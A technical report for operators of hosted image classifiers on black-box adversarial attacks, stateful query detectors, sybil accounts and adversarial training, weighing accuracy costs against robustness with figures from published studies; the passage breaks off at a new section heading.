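# Defending a hosted model against black-box adversarial attacks: accuracy costs, multiple accounts and scale

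## What a black-box attack is and what the operator of a model can see

Many machine-learning models are hosted, meaning that a company (the operator) keeps the model on its own servers, and users send inputs and receive outputs through an interface. Examples include commercial image-recognition services such as Google Cloud Vision and an email provider's spam filter, where users can see whether a message went to the spam folder but not how the filter decided. In a black-box attack, someone with only an ordinary user's access tries to make such a model fail. The attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "dog", often with a confidence score for every possible label.

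### Adversarial examples in numbers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, write this as two conditions on an original input x and its altered version x′:

d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the model, d is a measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without a budget the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the photograph of a dog with one of a cat and the model would be right to answer "cat". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

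CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of 60,000 small colour images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change it by at most 4. Researchers write this budget as ε = 4/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 could then become anything from 116 to 124. Nobody would notice one such change, but the attacker can make 3,072 of them at once, each in whichever direction makes an error more likely.

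That budget caps the largest change to any single value, a distance known as ℓ∞. The other common choice, ℓ2, is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 4/255, or about 0.87. Moving one value from 0 to 255 gives a length of 1. The two changes are about the same size by ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows only the first. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless its author states both the distance and the budget.

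Researchers then calculate three percentages. If the model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker tries to alter each of those 900 and succeeds with 540, the attack success rate is 60%. For attacks that query the model, this rate also needs a stated limit on the number of queries. The model still labels 360 of the original 1,000 images correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy is 36%. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define attack success differently, counting every change in the model's answer even where the original answer was wrong. On their definition, attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the model's clean accuracy is 100%.

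Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. Computing it exactly would require checking every permitted perturbation, which is intractable even for very small networks, so researchers run particular attacks and report the accuracy that remains. A stronger attack can only lower that figure. Djilani and colleagues ran thirteen attacks at a budget of 4/255 on the same undefended model for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The most successful attack had a success rate of about 90%, while two had rates of at most 40%. An operator who tested with only those two would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

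### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, how quickly the model's error grows as that number rises or falls. One calculation covers all 3,072 numbers. The attacker then changes them slightly in the directions the gradient gives and computes it again. The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test of a system, and black-box attacks as the more practical threat, because they use only the interface that every customer has. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, with the attacker knowing, say, the model's architecture but not its weights.

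An attacker without the weights can proceed in two ways. One is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model for the same task whose weights the attacker has, and then tries them on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines the strict form, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the example. Examples that fool one model often fool another because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the label changes).

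In a query-based attack, the attacker sends an input to the target itself, reads the answer, adjusts the input and sends it again. The two routes can also be combined. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes hybrid attacks that use a surrogate to pick a good starting point or promising directions, and query the target only to refine the input. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that the best query-based methods were hybrids of this kind.

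How much a query helps the attacker depends on what the interface returns. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees the model's probabilities and can track the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the correct label "dog" has 0.80 and "cat" has 0.15, the margin is 0.65, and every small alteration that shrinks it is progress. In the label-only setting (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only "dog" until the predicted label changes. Some interfaces fall in between and return scores for only the few most likely labels.

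### Why query-based attacks send near-copies

Suppose a model has only two input numbers, a and b, and two labels. At a = 0.50 and b = 0.50, it gives the correct label a score of 0.80, and the label flips if that score drops below 0.50. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.10. An attacker with the weights could calculate which way to move each number, but one without them has to query the model. Raising a to 0.51 and leaving b at 0.50 gives a score of 0.79. Returning a to 0.50 and raising b to 0.51 gives 0.83. The score therefore falls by about 1 for each unit of a and rises by about 3 for each unit of b, so the attacker should raise a and lower b.

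If those slopes hold, a move to (0.55, 0.45) brings the score to 0.60. The attacker measures the slopes again there, because they may have changed, and a second step to (0.60, 0.40) brings the score to 0.40 and flips the label. The attack takes seven queries, all within 0.10 of the starting point in each number. Distant queries would not have worked, because the score at (0.90, 0.10), for example, shows something about the model there, but not which way the score falls near the start or which of the two numbers caused the difference.

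Real inputs have far more than two numbers. The same procedure takes 3,073 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image, one at the current position and one for each colour value, so ten steps take 30,730. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a size Zheng and colleagues used in their tests, has 268,203 values. ZOO, an early attack that *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) cites as a well-known example, estimates slopes from such small differences. Later attacks save queries by changing many values at once in random directions, or they skip the slopes and keep any random change that lowers the score. Each trial is still the current image plus a small alteration.

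With labels alone, the two-variable attacker would have received the same answer to the first three queries and learned nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an input that already gets the wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Near the decision boundary, the attacker queries many neighbouring points and infers the boundary's direction from which side each one falls on. A yes-or-no answer carries much less information than a score, so these attacks need more queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, put the number at up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries.

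*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of a thousand to a million queries per attack, while NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The figures differ partly because researchers have spent years reducing the count, and partly because it depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries and that using a surrogate model reduces the number. Operators should therefore plan for attacks of only a few hundred queries.

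The budget also keeps queries similar, because two queries that each lie within ε of the same original lie within 2ε of each other. Attacks that start from a different picture send their first queries outside that range, but Chen and colleagues point out that successive queries still stay close to each other, because each step is small and the attacker has to sample around the current position. An attacker who knows that the operator is looking for near-copies can try to make the queries look less alike. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against a particular defence.

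### What reaches the operator

The operator receives every query in full, knows which account sent it and when, and has the model's complete output even where the user sees only a label. What the operator lacks is any view of the attacker's own computer. A query-based attack therefore leaves a long trail of near-copies, whereas a strict transfer attack leaves one query, the finished adversarial example, which looks like any other picture. Chen and colleagues accept that monitoring of queries cannot, by definition, detect such an attack. (An attacker who trains the surrogate on the target's answers does send queries, but these need not resemble one another.)

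Li and colleagues considered this a minor gap in 2020 because transfer attacks had low success rates and effective defences existed. The first reason now looks weak for undefended models. LGV, which reached 90% in the tests by Djilani and colleagues, is a pure transfer attack, and it matched or beat the attacks that also sent queries. The conditions favoured it because the surrogate and target came from the same family of networks and both had standard training on ImageNet. An attacker who knows little about the target's task or training data should expect a lower success rate.

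Inspecting each input on its own for signs of tampering would catch both kinds of attack if it worked. But NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors, and that later work found detecting adversarial examples to be about as hard as building a model that resists them.

Near-identical queries are also weaker evidence of an attack than they may seem. Lee and colleagues give the example of a security camera, whose successive frames are almost identical but harmless, and they note that an attacker can hide the attack among ordinary queries. If a detector flags the camera, that is a false positive. The detector's false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries that it wrongly treats as an attack.

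Not every real attacker uses optimisation. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, which also do not leave a long series of queries for the operator to see.

### Many accounts, one attacker

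Operators usually attach queries to accounts, but an attacker can open more than one. Sybil accounts are several accounts controlled by one person who passes for several users. The term comes from research on peer-to-peer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent people from forging them under realistic conditions. It also showed that if identities are not all checked at the same time, one participant can present any number of them, because it can reuse the same resources to pass each check.

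The operator of a hosted model is a central authority for its own service, so it can demand a credit card or phone number and refuse one it has seen before. This makes additional accounts cost money but doesn't make them impossible to get, and papers differ on how much protection it provides. Chen and colleagues assume that each account has some practical cost and judge a defence by how many accounts an attack uses up. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls many accounts and internet addresses and switches to the next one after each ban. Cheap accounts give the attacker an advantage. If an attack of 10,000 queries is spread over 100 accounts, a monitor that checks each account separately has only 100 queries per account to examine. With 10,000 accounts, it has only one query per account and nothing to compare it with.

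### Defences with and without memory

The choice of defence depends on whether it stores earlier queries. A stateless defence does not, so it handles each query as if it were the first. The number of accounts an attacker uses makes no difference to it, since the thousandth near-copy of a query gets the same treatment whoever sends it. It can also work against transfer attacks. But it can only change the model or its answers, for instance by training the model differently or blurring the scores it returns, and those changes affect ordinary users too. NIST describes the resulting trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

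A defence with memory stores past queries and flags new ones that resemble them too closely. Chen and colleagues proposed this approach and named it stateful detection. It can work without changing the model or its answers, so it affects honest users only when the detector mistakes their queries for an attack. The operator has to decide whose queries to compare. Comparing queries only within each account keeps customers' pictures separate, but an attacker can evade detection by spreading queries over enough accounts. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, which removes the advantage of sybil accounts but requires searching everyone's traffic and may flag honest queries from unrelated users because they look alike.

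## What a usable defence must satisfy, and how each condition is measured

A defence can have high robust accuracy and still be unusable, because it rejects too many honest customers, costs too much to run, or fails once the attacker opens a second account. To compare defences, an operator needs figures for six conditions.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users lose little accuracy | Clean accuracy with and without the defence, on the same inputs |
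| The defence rejects few honest queries | False positive rate on real traffic, including users who send similar inputs |
| Extra accounts do not help the attacker | Attack success rate when each query comes from a new account |
| Costs stay affordable as traffic grows | Added time per query, and storage per million queries |
| The defence holds against someone who knows it, waits and retries | Success rate of an adaptive attack, added up over repeated attempts |
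| The defence covers the main kinds of attack | Separate success rates for score-based, label-only and transfer attacks |

### What ordinary users lose

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled adversarial examples as training data. They then ran Square, a score-based attack that alters random square patches of the image, at a budget of 8/255. The normal model's accuracy fell from 93.07% to 42.67%, while the adversarially trained model's fell only from 82.60% to 81.32%. The adversarially trained model is therefore far more accurate under attack, but without attacks it gives about ten more wrong answers per hundred queries.

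A detector does not change the model, but wrongly rejecting queries lowers the accuracy users get. Suppose a model labels 91.48% of ordinary inputs correctly and its detector rejects 0.2% of honest queries. If the rejection rate is the same for queries the model would have labelled correctly and incorrectly, users receive a correct answer to 91.48% × 0.998, or about 91.3%, of their queries. This is the figure to compare with the clean accuracy of a defence that rejects nothing.

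Instead of rejecting a flagged query, some detectors, such as AdvQDet, return the stored answer to the most similar earlier query. Ali, Azad and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that if a false alarm matches a user's image to one of a different class, the user gets a wrong answer. These errors should also count against clean accuracy.

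A low average false positive rate can also hide a group of customers who lose many of their queries. If customers who send 1% of the traffic suffer all the false positives, an average rate of 0.2% means they lose a fifth of their queries. These customers are likely to be people whose inputs naturally look alike, such as the security-camera owner from the previous section. Images of road signs can also look alike, and Ali and colleagues measured false positive rates above 70% for one speed-limit sign, even at the less sensitive of two settings. A false positive rate measured on varied photographs is therefore a poor guide for a service with customers like these.

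### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 are part of attacks. Its detector flags 90% of attack queries and 0.2% of legitimate ones. That produces 90 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are real.

Catching more attacks would hardly change this. Even with 100% detection, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real, because honest queries outnumber attack queries by about 10,000 to one. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest query in 11,000. A test on 10,000 honest images can't establish a rate that low, because a detector that met the target would raise only about one false alarm.

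The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. If the operator closes an account at the first alarm, about 22 honest queries trigger a closure for every attack query that does. Waiting for a second alarm from the same account would close far fewer honest accounts. Suppose 100,000 honest users send ten queries each in a day, and false alarms occur at random. Only about 18 of those users would trigger two or more alarms that day, while an attacker who sent all 100 attack queries from one account would trigger about 90 alarms.

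Both assumptions can fail. The camera owner's false alarms come in long runs, so a second alarm is weak evidence against that account. An attacker who opens a new account for each query never triggers a second alarm on any account.

### Many accounts, growing traffic and a patient attacker

That last possibility is why the number of accounts needs its own test. Eykholt and colleagues ran their main detection experiments with a single attacking user and acknowledge that this makes detection much easier. Good results from such a test do not show that a defence meets the third condition.

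A detector that compares queries across all accounts, as Blacklight does, needs a larger memory. The AdvQDet paper estimates that storing 100 queries for each of a million users takes about 95 GB, or just under one kilobyte per query. That space would hold 100 days of traffic for the service with a million queries a day, but only one day for a service with 100 million. Many companies can afford that much storage, but the detector also has to search it for every query while the customer waits for an answer. A measurement of the detector's overhead therefore needs to include both the size of the memory and the search time at that size.

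Operators can limit these costs by deleting old records, but an attacker can exploit the deletion. Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who stops when detected, waits for the shared memory to expire, and starts again from a different random point, using another account if necessary. Eykholt and colleagues tested a related weakness in a detector that stored only the last 50 queries, by simulating an attacker who put harmless images between attack queries. The Square attack succeeded in 13 of 100 trials with no harmless queries and in 23 with 35 rounds of them between attack rounds. With longer gaps, the attacker succeeded almost every time.

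A memory of 50 queries is tiny, and an attacker would have to send more queries to fill a larger one. But if all users share a memory of fixed size, other customers' traffic pushes out the old queries without the attacker having to send any extra.

Retries can also defeat a defence that has no memory. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to alter than others, so researchers have to measure the cumulative rate. The adversarially trained model that kept 81.32% accuracy under Square shows how much the stopping rule matters. When Eykholt and colleagues let the attack continue in rounds until it won, it won all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. (If each round started from the previous round's output, the total change may have exceeded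 the 8/255 budget, which would make this result less alarming.)

### How many defences have passed broad tests

A defence that stops white-box attacks can still fail against black-box ones. This can happen with gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attacker without making the model's decisions more robust. A black-box attack that never uses the target's gradient can still succeed. Such defences could pass earlier tests, which mainly used white-box attacks because researchers reasoned that an attacker with the weights is the strongest kind.

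In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) looked for this problem in nine defences, most of them from leading machine-learning conferences. Their strongest attacker had the original training images, labelled them by querying the defended model, and trained a surrogate on those labels for a transfer attack. They measured a defence's improvement as the percentage of the resulting adversarial examples that the defended model labelled correctly, minus the percentage for an undefended model. If the undefended model labelled 40% correctly and the defended model 65%, the improvement would be 25 percentage points.

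Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10, and seven of nine did on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Only BUZz gained more than 25 points on both. It runs several classifiers, each of which is given a copy of the image altered by a different secret transformation, and rejects the input unless they all agree. Its strongest version gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 and lost 17 points of clean accuracy.

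The other two exceptions did not carry over from one dataset to the other. The Odds are Odd, a statistical test, gained up to 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 but averaged only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. BaRT, which applies a random series of image transformations, helped on Fashion-MNIST but reduced clean accuracy by about 15 points. On CIFAR-10, its most aggressive version reduced clean accuracy to about 48% and mostly did worse under attack than no defence. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on one dataset will work on the service's own data.

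These results are now dated, and they don't cover query-only attacks or adversarial training, both of which matter here. Mahmood and colleagues left out query-only attacks because they thought a little randomness in the model was enough to deter them, and adversarial training because they wanted to isolate the effect of each defence.

Later work is more favourable to adversarial training. When Djilani and colleagues ran their attacks against an adversarially trained version of the same ImageNet network, none succeeded more than 17% of the time at a budget of 4/255. Models that resisted AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, generally resisted black-box attacks too. One exception, which combined a robust model with a standard one, ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse than simpler defended models against several transfer attacks. Adversarial training can therefore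 be effective, but Eykholt and colleagues lost accuracy when they used it, so it may fail the first condition.

Stateful detectors were meant to protect a model without reducing its accuracy. The designers of three recent detectors claimed that a leading adaptive attack never succeeded against their systems. Ali and colleagues defeated all three, but their success rate varied by detector.

### A test protocol for detectors

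To make such claims comparable, Ali and colleagues propose five tests for stateful detectors:

- Measure the false positive rate. AdvQDet's designers had not reported one.
- Use more than one distance measure. GWAD, another of the three detectors, had no published results for ℓ∞, and QPA, the third, had been tested almost entirely with ℓ2.
- Restart the attack from different random starting points and count the successes from all runs together. This shows whether the operator can afford to clear the detector's memory. None of the three designers had done it.
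- Use several realistic perturbation budgets.
- Design an adaptive attack to avoid that particular detector.

For the adaptive attack, Ali and colleagues apply the perturbation budget only to the final adversarial example and let the attacker send any image before that. This is the right rule for an operator, because a customer can send any picture. It also removes an assumption behind many detectors that every query in an attack must look like the original image.

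The protocol covers false positives and persistence well, but these are only two of the six conditions. It does not measure clean accuracy, search time or the number of accounts. Ali and colleagues ran only score-based attacks and left label-only attacks for future work. They also note that nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors against transfer attacks. An operator who uses the protocol has to add those measurements. Djilani and colleagues found that one transfer attack's success rate against a strongly defended model rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the surrogates included adversarially trained models. Anyone can download such models, so a transfer test that uses only standard surrogates will make the defence look better than it is.

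### Outdated targets and large budgets

The same researchers criticise black-box attack studies for using small, undefended models and large perturbation budgets. Some work on transfer attacks allows changes of 16/255, four times the budget Djilani and colleagues consider reasonable for ImageNet. When they raised the budget to 16/255 and doubled the number of queries, the gap between the defended and undefended models narrowed. Old targets and large budgets make attacks look more dangerous than they would be against a current defended model.

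This criticism also applies to some of the evidence against detectors. Ali and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.09 (about 13/255 to 23/255) against AdvQDet and QPA, although their attack on GWAD also worked on most images at 0.01, which is less than 3/255. They argue that the objects in the pictures remain easy to recognise and that other researchers have used budgets as large. Their argument is fair if the operator is concerned about pictures that a person would still label correctly, but less convincing if the attack also has to escape notice. A detector that fails at 23/255 may still work at 4/255, so an operator should look for attack success rates at several budgets and decide which budgets matter for the service.

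Eykholt and colleagues argue more broadly that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect against an attacker with unrestricted access, yet accept attacks that rest on implausible assumptions. Their example is a published attack on a model that detects improper access to hospital records. It assumes that a doctor or nurse has the model's weights and knows at least 30% of a week's access records, about 24,700 entries. They estimate that a physician would see about 140 in a week. They also note that all 31 defences against such attacks in a widely used software library either change the model or filter its inputs. None monitors users, although operators of other online systems routinely do.

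### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that research has concentrated on the wrong attackers. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their study of 100 phishing pages, described in the previous section, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

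Blurring a logo takes almost no effort, so an attacker has little reason to run an optimisation if that works. But this evidence can't establish that computed attacks are rare. The researchers admit that they can't tell a computed example from a lucky guess by inspection. They also examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so the sample would exclude any phishing page that it confidently classified as legitimate. And the phishers couldn't see the detector's output directly, whereas customers of a hosted model receive an answer to every query.

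A contest in 2021 offers a closer comparison, because the entrants could query seven phishing detectors and see their scores. Four teams got all ten test pages past all seven. The winning pair used only 320 queries, but they changed the pages by hand with expert knowledge and finished on day 42. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries and had probably automated most of its work. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The contest also suggests that a defence that depends on seeing thousands of queries would miss a skilled person who needs a few hundred.

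In many real systems, the model is only one of several obstacles to an attacker. At Facebook, spam has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a model judges the content. The check for automated behaviour is meant to stop anyone who queries the system repeatedly within a short time, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. A model behind such checks can have a weaker defence of its own than one that answers anyone with an account.

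The field evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, and attackers' costs may have changed since then. This evidence supports asking what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain, but it is too limited to justify ignoring computed attacks.

### How strict the conditions should be

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question of cost into a break-even rule. Let A be the undefended model's accuracy, p the share of queries that are adversarial, and z the accuracy that the defence costs. They assume that every attack fools the undefended model and that the defended model gets attack inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. If all errors are equally costly, the defence breaks even when

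z = A × p

If the undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of queries are adversarial, the defence can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. If 100 queries in a million are adversarial, the permitted loss falls to about 0.01 points.

Errors are seldom equally harmful, though. A fraudulent loan may cost the bank far more than an ordinary mistaken approval, because the borrower never intended to repay it. Under the same assumptions, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which lost 10.47 points, would break even at 100 adversarial queries in a million only if a successful attack did about 1,300 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For the detector in the base-rate example, the ratio is about 20, because the detector withholds about 1,830 correct answers a day and stops 90 attack queries.

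Both ratios assume that each attack query does harm by itself. If the 100 queries are steps in a single attack, only the finished adversarial example does damage, and the ratios become roughly a hundred times larger. However, a service known to be easy to fool may attract more attacks.

In most services, the first two conditions should therefore have the strictest limits, because failing them affects every customer even when nobody attacks. The resistance required can depend on how much damage one successful attack would do. If an attacker gains little from each success, a defence that makes attacks slow and expensive may be enough, even if a determined expert could beat it. If one success could cause serious harm, the operator has to test the defence against someone who knows how it works and keeps trying. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, although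 they consider black-box evasion a realistic threat. They recommend cheaper measures first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or retraining the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working.

All these calculations depend on p, which operators rarely know. Raff and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of the model's answers to find an upper bound for p. This works well if attacks are common. If 100 queries in a million are attacks, the operator would have to check about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one attack, and the person checking would still have to recognise it as an attack.

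## Training the model to resist altered inputs

Adversarial training changes only how the model learns, leaving the interface and the accounts as they are. It produced the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section that withstood the Square attack but gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred ordinary queries. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and some have tried to reduce it by training the model to resist only attackers who can't see its weights.

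### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average loss on a set of labelled images. The loss is a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which comes to 0.22 for a probability of 0.80 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.10. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

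min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max of L(x′, y; w) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here w is the set of weights, y is the correct label of image x, and L is the loss. The part in brackets is the attacker's task, which is to find the altered image x′ with the highest loss. The trainer's task is to find weights that keep even this loss low. Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a large network, so training alternates between an approximate attack and a correction:

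1. Take a batch of training images and change each one at random within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has left the budget. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. Take the next batch and search again from the beginning, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst.

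The search in step 2 is a white-box attack known as projected gradient descent (PGD). With ten search steps, each adjustment of the weights takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) gives a training time of up to 40 hours per model on a graphics processor. The operator must repeat this computation whenever the model needs retraining, but not for each query.

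In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets, using the same budget for training and attack. Their normally trained network classified 92.20% of unaltered images correctly.

| Budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, normal training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
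|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Protection up to 2/255 reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points, while protection up to 8/255 reduced it by more than 12. Including unaltered images in every batch raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training at a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy.

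### A task in which the loss is unavoidable

To explain the loss of accuracy, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong number, which equals the correct label with probability p, and many weak numbers, which are only slightly related to the label. Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak numbers, each with a mean of +0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of about 1. A single weak number is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

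An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.06 can shift every weak number in a class +1 input down by that amount, which gives those numbers exactly the distribution they have in class −1. A classifier that uses only the weak numbers is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong number is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this number is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

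The theorem covers every classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, accuracy under attack is capped at 19%. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong number points to the wrong class while the weak numbers point to the right one. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these, except that the strong number is right. No classifier can tell the two cases apart. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can rely on the strong number in at most a fifth of the conflicting cases (1% out of 5%). Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. Making its errors on other clean inputs would raise its accuracy under attack by less. At 96% clean accuracy, the cap rises to 76%.

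Neither better training nor more data can remove this conflict. Hiding the weights doesn't help either, because the attacker in the proof makes the same shift against every classifier and needs no queries. But the theorem applies only to data of this kind and to budgets of at least twice the weak numbers' average. It doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. Tsipras and colleagues did find a similar pattern in simple classifiers for handwritten digits, where adding weakly related pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

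### Choosing a balance with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to flip the answer. The model in the first section with 90% clean accuracy and 36% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 54%, which add up to a robust error of 64%.

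Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For two classes it minimises the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ)

Here y is +1 or −1, f(x) is a score whose sign is the model's answer, and φ is a penalty that grows as its input falls. The term with y penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The term with x′ penalises any permitted change that moves the score towards the other label, whether or not the original answer was correct. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

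The weighting λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. A large λ brings f(x) · f(x′) / λ close to zero whatever the scores are, so the robustness term hardly varies and training mainly improves clean accuracy. A small λ gives robustness more influence. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as λ grows and towards the second as it shrinks.

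The effect of the weight on robustness varies by dataset. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained several TRADES models with different weights. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, a sixfold increase in the weight raised robust accuracy from 79.90% to 82.13% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.27% to 88.92%. On CIFAR-10, the same increase raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. An operator can therefore train a few versions and pick the one that fits the service. Splitting the error into two parts does not prove that one must rise when the other falls, since a model could in principle have neither.

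### Whether real images are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues argue that such a model exists for real images, because images of different classes don't lie side by side like the strips. They found the closest pair of training images from different classes in each of four collections. In CIFAR-10 that pair was 0.212 apart by ℓ∞, so at least one colour value differed by about 54 levels out of 255. If an attacker moved both images 8 levels towards each other, they would still be 38 levels apart. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the other three collections also had gaps of more than twice the usual budget.

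A gap of this size provably makes perfect robustness possible. A classifier could measure the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and pick the closest class. An unaltered dog picture is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 54 levels from every other class. After a change of 8 levels, it is still at most 8 from the dog class and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier still picks "dog".

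That classifier would need every possible image of each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between classes in a sample doesn't guarantee one across all images, but they expect very close pairs from different classes to be too rare to matter on these test sets. They also point out that inputs from different classes can be arbitrarily close in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, and conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

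The measurement is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because a sample from the artificial task would also show wide gaps between classes. With 10,000 weak numbers that each vary by about 1, even the closest two inputs from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one number. That is over 60 times the budget of 0.06, but the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on that task. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore can't show whether photographs contain the same conflict between accuracy and robustness.

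Human vision may be better evidence that accuracy and robustness can coexist, because people recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't affect them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models also use patterns that people ignore and that small pixel changes can disrupt.

Training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a family of artificial tasks. Each has a perfectly robust classifier, but a simple learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy by using the sign of a single input number. Suppose an attacker can flip that sign but can't change 30 other yes-or-no values, which determine the label by an arbitrary rule. Anyone who knew the rule could write down a robust classifier, but learning the rule from examples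 could require seeing all 2³⁰ combinations of the values, about a billion.

### Limited data and small networks

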